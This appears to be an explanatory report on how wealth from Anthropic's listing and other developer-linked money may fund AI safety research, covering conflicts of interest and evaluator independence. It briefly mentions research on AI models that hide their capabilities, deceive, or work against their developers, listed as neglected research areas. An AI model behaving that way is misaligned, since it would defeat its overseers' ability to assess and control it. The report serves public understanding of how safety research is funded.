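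On those figures, the company would supply about 70% of what looks like private giving by its staff. A nonprofit that accepts personal donations but refuses corporate money would need to decide how to classify a matched gift, since the employee may choose the cause but most of the value comes from new Anthropic shares.

Other shareholders bear much of the cost of the match because issuing shares for it dilutes their stakes. Anthropic recorded $541 million in matching expenses for 2025, about 4% of its operating costs. Weinberg describes the expense as an early sign of the wealth about to reach nonprofits in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

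The staff pledges are firmer than the founders' in some ways. The company set out its commitments in plan documents filed with the regulator. Many staff are likely to give through donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants over time. Donors cannot take back shares they put in such a fund. However, the law sets no deadline for the fund to pass the money on, so years can go by before any working charity receives it.

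#### A fund that Anthropic owns

In October 2026 the company also created the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and gave it about 847 million shares, 5% of the total, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as possible uses, for example to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. In it, the company promises that none of the shares will fund lobbying or political giving.

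The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not an independent charity as its name suggests. Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure, the board decides what the fund pays out. Giving shares to the fund therefore moved them from the parent company to a subsidiary. Anthropic says it chose this form to allow different kinds of giving, which is plausible because a tax-exempt charity would face tighter limits. The form also means that no outside trustees can insist on a payout.

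Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a comparison of the announcement with the S-1, also notes that Anthropic didn't mention a shareholder vote when it reported that it had contributed the shares. Eight days earlier, it had said that the contribution was subject to shareholders' approval.

The board may, but need not, add shares worth up to 2% of the company to the fund each time Anthropic's share price rises 50% above the last milestone. The starting price is $83, so the first milestone is $124.50. A milestone counts as reached only if the closing price was above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days and the average over the last ten days is also above it.

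More important for safety research, Anthropic plans to keep its own work on AI safety and interpretability, the study of how models work inside, outside the fund. The company says this work belongs in the company because it has commercial as well as public value. The fund could still support outside safety groups, but Anthropic has not said that it will.

The table gives each source of money at the listing price.

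| Source | Value at $83 a share | Who chooses the recipients | Legal force | When shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112bn | Each founder | None | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Staff pledges and company match | About $66bn | Mainly the employees | Completed gifts are final; the match follows the plan's terms | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | Anthropic's board, for now | Shares contributed, but to Anthropic's own subsidiary | No timetable |

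Most staff are subject to a lock-up, which bars them from selling shares for up to 180 days after the listing. It runs to mid-May 2027 but could end earlier, once the company has reported first-quarter results. The founders must wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. Some staff already have cash, because Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, and non-founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading.

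### How much could reach safety research

At the listing price, the founders' pledge is worth $112 billion. If they honour it, give 2% of it to AI safety and spread that money evenly over ten years, AI safety would receive $2.24 billion, or $224 million a year. That is about 40% of the $566 million that Manifund counted from safety philanthropists in 2025, and about 12% of the $1.85 billion it expects in 2026. The founders would rank third on the 2026 list, behind Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation and just ahead of Longview.

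The 2% figure is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If the founders gave about 9% of their pledge to AI safety, they would match Coefficient's expected 2026 spending every year for a decade. But at Anthropic's early-2026 valuation, 2% would yield only about $76 million a year. The calculation also leaves out gifts from staff, which would add about $130 million a year if 2% of their pledges and the company's match went to safety over the same ten years.

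There are reasons to expect safety to get more than 2%. Effective altruists have treated AI risk as a priority for years, and Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Anthropic founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have signed a public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Both also work on AI, so they are unlikely to overlook AI safety.

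The same donors may give much of their money to other causes. Effective altruists also support global health and animal welfare, and Amodei's January 2026 essay on the risks of AI tied the founders' pledge to the danger of extreme concentrations of wealth. At least one founder is due to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Anthropic's recent commitments include $200 million for work on AI and jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but this is political spending rather than research funding.

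New donors would not necessarily bring new judgement either. A software engineer with $20 million to give away and a demanding job will probably want advice, which Coefficient and Longview already offer. As Transformer points out, Anthropic's employees can hardly correct Coefficient's blind spots if they leave their decisions to Coefficient. Hundreds of new donors could then end up funding much the same work that is funded now.

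Donations from Anthropic's founders would make more of the field's money depend on a developer's share price. The OpenAI Foundation, with about 14% of the 2026 total, is the only funder in Manifund's table whose money plainly comes from a developer. Adding $224 million a year from Anthropic's founders, which assumes they give 2% of their pledge to safety, would raise the developers' share to about 23%. If they gave 10%, it would be about 46%.

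A safety group has little reason to hold back criticism to protect Anthropic's share price. One critical report is unlikely to move the price of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and the group would bear only a tiny part of any resulting loss to philanthropy. It has more to fear from annoying a particular donor. A bigger danger to the field as a whole is that a fall in AI shares would cut many budgets at once, perhaps just when a serious accident had made outside scrutiny more valuable.

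### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation already has the kind of wealth that Anthropic's donors are waiting for. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the company's value rose far enough. It announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and AI resilience but set no date for spending it.

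Its safety grants so far are tiny compared with that stake. Even all the AI resilience grants it was finalising in June 2026 totalled just over $130 million, about 0.1% of what its shares were worth in October 2025. Without a published list of those grants, outsiders cannot calculate how much it has paid safety researchers or check whether OpenAI's critics are among them.

If the Foundation gave 2% of its $130 billion stake to AI safety over ten years, it would spend $260 million a year, close to Manifund's estimate of $250 million for all of 2026. A developer-linked donor may therefore already be giving at about the rate assumed for Anthropic's founders in the example above.

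The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's business, whereas Anthropic's board runs the Public Benefit Fund. The Foundation has more formal independence than the Fund, because a charity's directors must put its purpose first and the company cannot legally order it to make or refuse a grant. But the Foundation is also responsible for overseeing the company, so if it pays for research that finds OpenAI's models unsafe, the findings could reflect badly on its oversight and lower the value of its shares.

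Anthropic's founders and staff will give as individuals, so no single office can turn down a critic on behalf of them all. A safety group that one employee refuses to fund can ask another, which it could not do with the OpenAI Foundation. This will help more if the employees disagree about what good safety research is.

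## Three views of safety research paid for by developers

People who agree on the facts about these ties still disagree about how much the ties matter. Some think developer money will bias safety research towards the donors' interests, or already has. Others accept the conflict of interest in exchange for more funding and careful people inside the companies. Advocates of auditing think that disclosure, recusal and outside checks can keep the conflict under control. Few people hold any of these views without qualification. Jaan Tallinn, for example, defends his investments in AI companies but concedes a good deal to those who refused to invest.

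### The money compromises the field

An essayist in the effective altruism movement made this case at length in spring 2026, soon after Transformer reported on the giving planned at Anthropic. The essay describes a loop in which effective altruists decided that AI safety was a top priority, and some went to work for AI companies. The companies became enormously valuable and made their staff rich. The staff will give part of that wealth to causes the movement recommends, including the groups that evaluate and oversee the companies. The essayist called this a "Moloch", after the blogger Scott Alexander's name for traps in which everyone acts sensibly but the result is something nobody wanted.

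This can change the research even if no donor gives instructions. As the essayist wrote, "Nobody needs to make a phone call." Groups whose work suits Anthropic, such as those that design tests for its Responsible Scaling Policy, would attract money and grow. Groups that want the company to slow down or stop, such as the campaign group PauseAI, would get little. Philosophers of science have formally modelled this selection effect in other industries.

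One objection is that Anthropic employs thousands of people who disagree with one another, and some of them may well fund its critics. The essayist replied that the effect requires only "sufficient convergence, not unanimity". Anthropic's staff share colleagues, information, financial advisers and a stake in the company's share price. Someone who joins with an open mind about AI safety will probably absorb the company's idea of it over the years and experience this as learning. A reader added that the sorting starts earlier, since people who think building frontier models is a terrible idea rarely apply.

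On this view a group is captured once it loses the ability to publish findings that would hurt its donors, even if it never has any such findings. That makes capture hard to detect, because an ability that nobody has used leaves no record. To their credit, the essayist offered predictions for the next five years:

- Wealth from Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits.
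- Groups that recommend binding limits on developers will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
- METR will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

The essayist would admit to being wrong if over half the money came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

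The 40% threshold is within reach. At the listing price, the founders' pledge and the staff's pledges with the company match are worth about $178 billion. If the donors gave 7% of that to AI safety over ten years, they would give about $1.25 billion a year. That would be 40% of the total if added to the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects from all funders in 2026. Gifts by early investors who sell Anthropic shares would also count. The prediction about growth is a weaker test, since donors may give less to groups that favour binding limits simply because they think those groups are wrong.

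Tallinn does not fit this view well. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, yet his published grant priorities have included legal liability, certification of data centres, speed limits and a global off-switch for AI. One critic told him that these priorities were too soft, because developers could go along with complicated monitoring schemes and undermine them later, and urged him to fund local campaigns against new data centres. Tallinn thanked the critic and passed the comments on to the people updating the list. He does not seem to have chosen these priorities to protect his shares, though the grants he has made would be stronger evidence.

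#### Investing as endorsement

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when the company was worth $1 billion. He did not want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. He also worried about "becoming biased in favor of Anthropic in my thoughts and speech".

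Dai suspected that Anthropic had approached people worried about AI risk partly to gain their implicit approval. He had also considered that the company might want them to hold it to account. But as he remembers the offer, a separate investment vehicle would have held the shares and its manager would have cast the votes. Anthropic told him that start-ups often do this, which he believed but did not find reassuring.

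Another commenter thought he was being too strict, because a small investor makes no difference to whether a company gets funded, and anyone can buy shares and state publicly that the purchase is not an endorsement. A third person disagreed, arguing that early money matters more than late money and that many of Anthropic's first employees joined because safety people seemed to approve of it. This person added that investors who criticise a company risk exclusion from its later funding rounds, and that the company's friends will put pressure on them. These claims rest on one person's sense of how start-ups work. In 2023, Tallinn complained publicly about developers he had backed, but it isn't known whether he lost anything by doing so.

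A shareholder can address the endorsement problem by publicly stating that his shares are not an endorsement. This doesn't remove the bias that Dai worried about in his own judgement, because the shareholder still owns the shares.

#### A movement that expects a windfall

A whole movement can also have a conflict of interest. One effective altruist pointed this out after someone estimated that sympathetic holders of Anthropic shares might have $5 billion to $30 billion or more. People in the movement who hope to receive some of that money have a reason to go easy on Anthropic. They might also be extra hard on OpenAI, or shade their policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. They might do this because they fear a donor would punish them otherwise, even if no donor would.

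The same person did not consider effective altruists a credible source on cryptocurrency or on Asana, the software company that Dustin Moskovitz co-founded. Those conflicts matter less in practice because the movement does little work on either subject, but its AI safety groups constantly have to judge Anthropic. Policymakers who learn of the tie could reasonably ask these groups to prove that it hasn't biased their advice, which is very hard to do in a technical field. OpenAI would have a strong incentive to remind policymakers of the tie.

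People in the movement openly attack Anthropic. One published a long dossier accusing its leaders of breaking promises, lobbying to weaken AI bills in California and New York, and loosening the Responsible Scaling Policy without admitting it. But an individual critic risks less than a nonprofit with salaries to pay. It would be more informative to compare how grant-funded groups respond when Anthropic and OpenAI do similar things.

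### Critics who see a bias towards alarm

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, thinks safety money distorts the debate in the other direction. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the rules written for its own benefit. Sacks held Anthropic mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. The reasoning is that a large developer can afford lawyers, tests and audits that would put a small rival out of business, so it gains from frightening legislators into requiring them.

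A month later, Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" paid for by effective altruist billionaires, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. She put the donors' total at more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest donor, and concluded that the movement was run from the top down.

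The total is believable, since Manifund counted $566 million for 2025 alone. But it includes money for studying or reducing the risk as well as publicising it, and grants for technical research do little to frighten the public. Sacks's evidence that the money changed opinion was a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the gap is almost no evidence that donations had an effect.

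Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. He gave no figures, but if he is right, donors have not had much success spreading their own fears. He also argued that a risk is no less serious because some rich people believe in it. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on managing the risks and that AI could bring enormous benefits.

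Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the accusation of regulatory capture "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic pays for political work on AI safeguards through its gifts to Public First Action, but critics within the safety movement accuse the company of trying to weaken state AI bills. Anthropic probably supports some rules and resists others, as most large companies do. Sacks's claim that it is "principally responsible" for state regulation goes further than this record supports.

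Sacks has interests of his own. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, describes him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) as an investor with extensive AI and cryptocurrency holdings who has steered federal policy to the industry's benefit. That is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't refute them, just as Tallinn's shares don't refute Tallinn's claims. The campaign has also outlasted the original quarrel. In September 2026, Curi and Caputo reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that people close to Trump were trying to make Dario Amodei the face of AI doom.

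Sacks and the Moloch essayist agree that donors' beliefs and interests steer the field, and each could be partly right about the direction. A group could exaggerate the danger of AI in general while being too lenient toward the company its donors own.

### The tie is worth its cost

Tallinn describes his policy as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and he thinks the policies of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute are similar. He says critics often ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it. He gives three reasons for investing: prominent AI founders can always raise money elsewhere, he can give more when he is richer, and the world will need his donations most if AI advances quickly.

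#### Would Anthropic have raised the money anyway?

Tallinn believes that without him Anthropic would have gone to venture capitalists from the start, as other companies founded by former OpenAI staff did, and might have got a better price for its shares. He thinks the founders chose investors like him because they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. He acknowledged that having such investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he was unsure. He had been hesitant about appearing to endorse the company, and discussed this with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares around that time. Looking back, he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

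The financing record neither confirms nor refutes this. FTX supplied most of Anthropic's second round, so the first two rounds are weak evidence of what ordinary venture capitalists would have paid. Tallinn also conceded that his critics have a point if they are judging a policy for everyone in his position rather than one person's choice. One investor who refuses changes nothing, but Anthropic might have struggled if everyone in the safety community had refused to invest in it, work for it or recommend it. The community would also have given up its influence over the company and, as it turned out, a great deal of money.

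This argument is mostly about whether Tallinn sped up AI development. Even if he is right that Anthropic would have found the money without him, his shares give him an interest in its success, and the people he funds know about those shares.

#### More money when it matters most

The case from wealth has become much stronger since Tallinn made it. Suppose a donor had invested $1 million in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion, and later share issues had cut the donor's stake by two-thirds. At the listing price, the shares would be worth about $500 million, close to the total Manifund counted for AI safety in 2025. A donor who refused such an investment on principle gave up enough money to nearly double the field's budget for a year.

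Dai does not regret refusing. When asked about the fortune he had missed, he said he found it hard to identify people or projects he could trust not to do more harm than good. He had often regretted earlier attempts to direct money to others. He gave the example of MIRI, which he thought should have been pushing for a pause when it was trying to build safe AI itself. Now that MIRI is pushing for one, he fears that it is overconfident and focuses too narrowly on one kind of risk. Few donors are as pessimistic as Dai, but his objection matters because a large gain is only worth a conflict of interest if the donor can spend it well.

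Tallinn's point about speed amounts to an argument for holding AI shares as insurance. The shares should be worth most if AI advances fast, which is also when he thinks safety research will need the most money. But this helps only if the holder can sell in time, and Tallinn admitted that much of his wealth was hard to sell and that his policy works poorly if dangerous AI arrives very soon. Even so, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he said that about half of his giving did not appear there. Anthropic's stock-market listing should make its early investors' shares much easier to sell.

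#### Safety-minded people inside the companies

Joe Carlsmith defended another kind of tie, working for a developer, when he left Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help Anthropic decide what character and values its Claude models should have. He took the job even though he thinks the technology that Anthropic and its rivals are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

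He nevertheless expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, because a frontier developer can do things that outsiders cannot. It can study the newest models and share the results, demonstrate dangerous behaviour in them, establish good practices for the industry, and argue for regulation with authority. He was less sure that Anthropic would do these things when they threatened its business. This doubt matters a great deal because independent research is most valuable when its findings could hurt the company.

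Before joining, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic on what he could publish. He needs approval to write about his own work there, but can write freely on other AI topics if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself and keeps the communications team informed. He still expected some informal pressure, and said he would treat a real loss of his public voice as a strong reason to leave. He acknowledged that he was adding to a worrying concentration of safety researchers at one company, which encourages groupthink and makes people less willing to criticise the company.

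Carlsmith's readers were more troubled by the shares in his pay. One argued that a person who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He said the shares might bias his estimate of the danger, or might leave the estimate intact but give him a personal reason to want the company to continue anyway.

He decided to accept the shares for now and keep the question open. He said he might give much of the money away, but that he also cared about security, his family and the freedom to change jobs. Another Anthropic employee said they had almost never thought about the share price when arguing internally for costly safety measures, and that colleagues and status were much stronger sources of bias. A reader reasonably replied that people do not notice everything that influences them.

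Some participants saw an advantage in holding shares, since a warning is more convincing when it costs the speaker money. One of them thought this works inside the company, where colleagues would lose money too, but fails in public, where many people believe talk of extinction is a sales pitch. Sacks's accusations suggest that this participant was right. Developers could avoid the problem by paying safety staff the same amount in cash, an idea Carlsmith raised. He noted that if the cash were worth much less than the shares, fewer good researchers would choose safety work.

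#### Does frontier research need a frontier developer?

Anthropic has long justified its existence by arguing that safety research needs frontier models, because the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. It acknowledged that such research could hasten the dangers it was meant to prevent. Moskovitz and others left talks with Amodei believing that the company would not push the frontier forward. Anthropic says it did push the frontier forward with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and some employees have said the company never committed not to.

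Safety researchers need to use a frontier model, but they do not need to own shares in its developer or work there. The argument that safety research requires frontier models therefore establishes less than its proponents sometimes suppose. METR, for example, has tried out its risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon without building a frontier model of its own. However, outside researchers depend on the developer's permission, and its own safety staff can usually see more.

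### Rules can contain the conflict

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) offered a way to narrow that gap, announcing that a team from METR had begun to receive access much like an employee's. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also wants them to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

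METR says its highest priority is accurate and impartial assessments. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" at a time when it still accepted donations from developers' staff. She said METR did not take donations from senior decision-makers and kept staff donations below half of its funding. METR's rules have become stricter since then, as the sums at stake have grown.

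METR also has many sources of income, including the Audacious Project (run from the conference organisation TED), the Pew and Packard charities, the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the EU's AI Office. A grantee with so many backers can lose one and keep operating. Some of the backers still have links to developers, and the ban on gifts from developers' staff does not cover them. For example, the donors include individuals from Jane Street, the trading firm that bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares, though it is unclear whether they own any themselves.

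The best evidence for this approach is the work it has produced. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR assess the danger from AI agents they were using internally. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for that, but the claim is specific, and making it falsely would seriously harm METR.

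#### Who pays the evaluator?

Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is harder to defend. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If spread evenly, Anthropic's yearly share would equal the total that Longview Philanthropy expects to give to AI safety in 2026. Anthropic said in the same announcement that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

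Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is a large consultancy with many other clients and may not need Anthropic's money to survive. But the team doing the work could still depend on the contract, and Anthropic's own standard rules out financial dependence.

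#### Can METR really check Anthropic?

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei promised to embed evaluators and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants would normally have to withdraw from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people being audited, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under such rules.

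METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, while Anthropic has 5,300 employees. Gyges is also right that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Better rules about money would not change this, because even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest would still need Anthropic's permission. The comparison with accountants is weaker. There are many accountants, but few people can tell whether a frontier model is hiding what it can do, and most of them know one another. A rule that excluded everyone with friends at a developer might leave only evaluators who could not do the job.

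Bak-Coleman (2026) made a more detailed criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which examined the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models. The standard's checklist covers work that evaluators do for a developer while they are assessing it, so it misses people who have just left the developer or are about to join. One person who worked on an assessment of Anthropic before its stock-market listing was in talks about a job there, but the answer on the form was still "No". Someone who had recently left OpenAI for METR contributed to the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the checklist did not mention this.

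Competitors' money can also create conflicts of interest. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, an AI research company, would assess it from the inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still owns those shares, the standard requires Goodfire to disclose them but does not bar it from the work for that reason alone.

These gaps are serious, but they are more a problem with one standard than with the idea of having rules. Bak-Coleman himself argues that medical journals and other fields closed similar loopholes long ago. His source for the job talks was METR's own published disclosures. METR's openness is encouraging, but the checklist missed the conflict, and a standard is supposed to work for less candid evaluators too.

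### Four questions of fact

Some of these disagreements are forecasts or value judgements that no study of funding will settle, such as whether the world is better off with Anthropic in it. Four are questions of fact:

1. Does the funder shape which questions researchers study? The Moloch essayist thinks Anthropic's donors will, by starving work that threatens the company, and Sacks thinks donors already do, by paying for alarm. Tallinn's defence can survive some influence of this kind, provided that the extra research is worth more than the research it displaces.
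2. Does the funder change the findings, or stop researchers from publishing them? If researchers reach the same conclusions whoever pays, most of the worry is about which projects get money. If they do not, honest people like Carlsmith and his colleagues cannot rely on their own sense of being unbiased.
3. Do people believe research less when a developer or its shareholders paid for it? If readers discount the work heavily, developer money could buy a great deal of sound research that persuades nobody. If they hardly notice who paid, the greater danger is that they trust biased work.
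4. Do safeguards such as disclosure, recusal and pooled funding actually reduce bias? METR's position depends on it. If they mainly make readers feel reassured, Dai's choice to stay away from the money altogether looks much wiser.

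## Does the funder shape which questions are studied?

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how industry funding could bias a field even if every researcher in it stays honest. The funder only has to find people whose methods already suit it and help them do more work. The Moloch essayist expects Anthropic's wealth to have this selection effect on AI safety, whereas critics of industry funding usually worry that it corrupts the researchers who take it.

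### How selection works

Suppose 100 research groups study whether a product is safe, and half use methods that favour the company that makes it. Each group publishes one paper a year, so half the papers are favourable. The company then funds the 50 groups whose methods it likes, and each starts publishing three papers a year. The field now produces 200 papers a year, and 150 of them (75%) are favourable, even though no group has changed its findings.

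The size of the shift depends on how common the favoured methods were and how much the funding raises output. If a fraction p of groups use favoured methods and funding multiplies their output by k, those groups produce a share pk / (pk + 1 − p) of all papers. If 10 out of 100 groups use favoured methods, tripling their output raises their share from 10% to 25%.

The bias can also build up over time, because productive groups train more students. In the first example, if new researchers learned their methods in proportion to the papers published, 75% of the next generation would start with favoured methods. The same funding would then raise the favourable share to 90%.

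Holman and Bruner took their real case from heart medicine. In 1979 Bernard Lown of Harvard proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, but he warned that the available drugs could make some patients worse. His group tested drugs by whether patients died, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quicker method, and it gradually became standard, even among researchers without company money.

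When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views suited the companies, and he had held them since before they funded him. He published prolifically and chaired a conference that the manufacturers convened on how regulators should evaluate such drugs. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

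To address the objection that money must have influenced these researchers without their noticing, Holman and Bruner simulated a field of 20 researchers whom money could not influence. The simulated researchers choose between giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and giving nothing, which succeeds 50% of the time. Each researcher's method makes both options look somewhat better or worse than they are. In each round, every researcher tries whichever option looks better, shares the data with colleagues and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability.

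The company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method exaggerates the drug's success rate by more than three percentage points. When a researcher occasionally leaves, the replacement copies the method of an existing member, usually someone productive. Even modest funding made the field significantly less likely to settle on the right answer. Funding did not have this effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company then had no one to favor.

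Independent funding can make this worse if it rewards productivity. Suppose a public agency pays for another 50 papers in the example of 100 groups. If it picks the groups with the longest publication lists, all the money goes to the groups the company funded, and the favourable share rises from 75% to 80%. If it ignores the papers the company paid for, all the groups look equally productive, and spreading the money evenly lowers the share to 70%. Holman and Bruner found the same pattern in their simulation.

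Ignoring company-funded papers requires knowing which papers those are, and disclosures are often incomplete. Allocating some funding at random does not require that information, and Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, found that it seemed to counteract the bias effectively. They also fixed a weakness in the original model, which assumed that the company knows from the start how each researcher's method will turn out. In their version, the company learns from results whom to fund, and it can still push the field towards the wrong answer.

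These models show that selection could bias AI safety research, but they don't estimate by how much. Whether selection does harm also depends on what the funder selects for. The models assume that the funder prefers the worse method. If it backs the more accurate method, the same selection effect moves the field towards the truth, which is what any good grantmaker is trying to do.

### Evidence from health and social media

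The broadest evidence that companies move research agendas comes from a 2018 review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney. They searched three databases for studies of corporate influence on the choice of research questions in any field. They left out work that looked only at methods or results, since whether sponsors also get friendlier findings is a separate matter. They found 36 articles, which University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises:

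- Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour products and activities that it can sell.
- Seven used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. These showed companies planning research agendas that would support their policy positions and protect them from lawsuits.
- Ten asked researchers about their own experience. People who took industry money tended to be more comfortable with industry's role in choosing topics.

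The internal documents are the best evidence of intent, but they come from industries with a lot to hide, and such documents usually become public because something has gone badly wrong. The surveys are weaker evidence because a researcher may not notice a gradual change in what seems worth studying. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* makes this criticism of the wider literature and notes that some studies found no significant skew in university research agendas.

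*Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues, 2017) compared the topics of industry-funded and other nutrition research, using 213 trials of ways to treat or prevent obesity through diet. Of the industry-funded trials, 33.1% addressed how people eat, compared with 66.9% of the others. Two-thirds of the industry-funded trials tested changes to specific nutrients. A company can add a nutrient to a product and advertise it, but it has little to sell to someone who eats less processed food.

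Few of the published studies disclosed food industry money, so Fabbri, Holland and Bero (2018) next started with the companies. For *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda*, they checked the websites of ten large food and drink firms. Only Coca-Cola and a research centre run by Mars listed their projects in enough detail to analyse. Of the 204 papers from those projects, 40.7% were about physical activity. Exercise is a reasonable thing to study, but this emphasis suited Coca-Cola, which wanted people to blame obesity on inactivity. The figure has no comparison group and covers only the two most open of the ten firms.

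Social media research is closer to AI research, because outside researchers in both fields depend on companies for data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) sorted 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals into five topics. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. The share was about the same for work on mental health, social networks and political behaviour.

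Company funding and collaboration were more common in work on how people share misinformation, and rare in work on how platforms shape what spreads. The first topic tends to examine users' choices, while the second is more likely to find fault with the product. The support was also very concentrated, with a tenth of the authors accounting for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had changed researchers' interests or had picked researchers whose interests already suited them. On Holman and Bruner's account, picking them would be enough to shape which questions are studied.

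### What AI developers study and leave out

Counts of AI developers' safety papers show similar gaps, though they are harder to interpret. The earliest detailed count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), found 80 papers on safe development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about training models with human feedback, 24% about interpreting what happens inside them, 13% about making them robust to unusual inputs and 11% about testing for dangerous capabilities. None were mainly about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, or about keeping a model under control when it may be working against its developer.

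Human feedback is a safety technique that also makes chatbots more helpful, so a developer would want to work on it even if it cared nothing about catastrophe. Delaney and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to forecast that companies would keep neglecting interactions between AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, and small deliberate demonstrations of deceptive or otherwise dangerous AI. They suggested that progress on these subjects might be slow without money from governments, philanthropists or universities.

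Outside funders have used similar arguments to raise money. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an appeal from a grantmaking fund, says that developers prefer work that suits their strengths. Its example is the joint fund that four large AI companies set up in 2023, which concentrated on attacking models to find weaknesses and testing them for dangerous capabilities. The joint fund is a clear case of developers' money going to particular questions. But the appeal also says that developers largely neglect robustness, among other areas, whereas Delaney and colleagues found more papers from developers on robustness than on testing.

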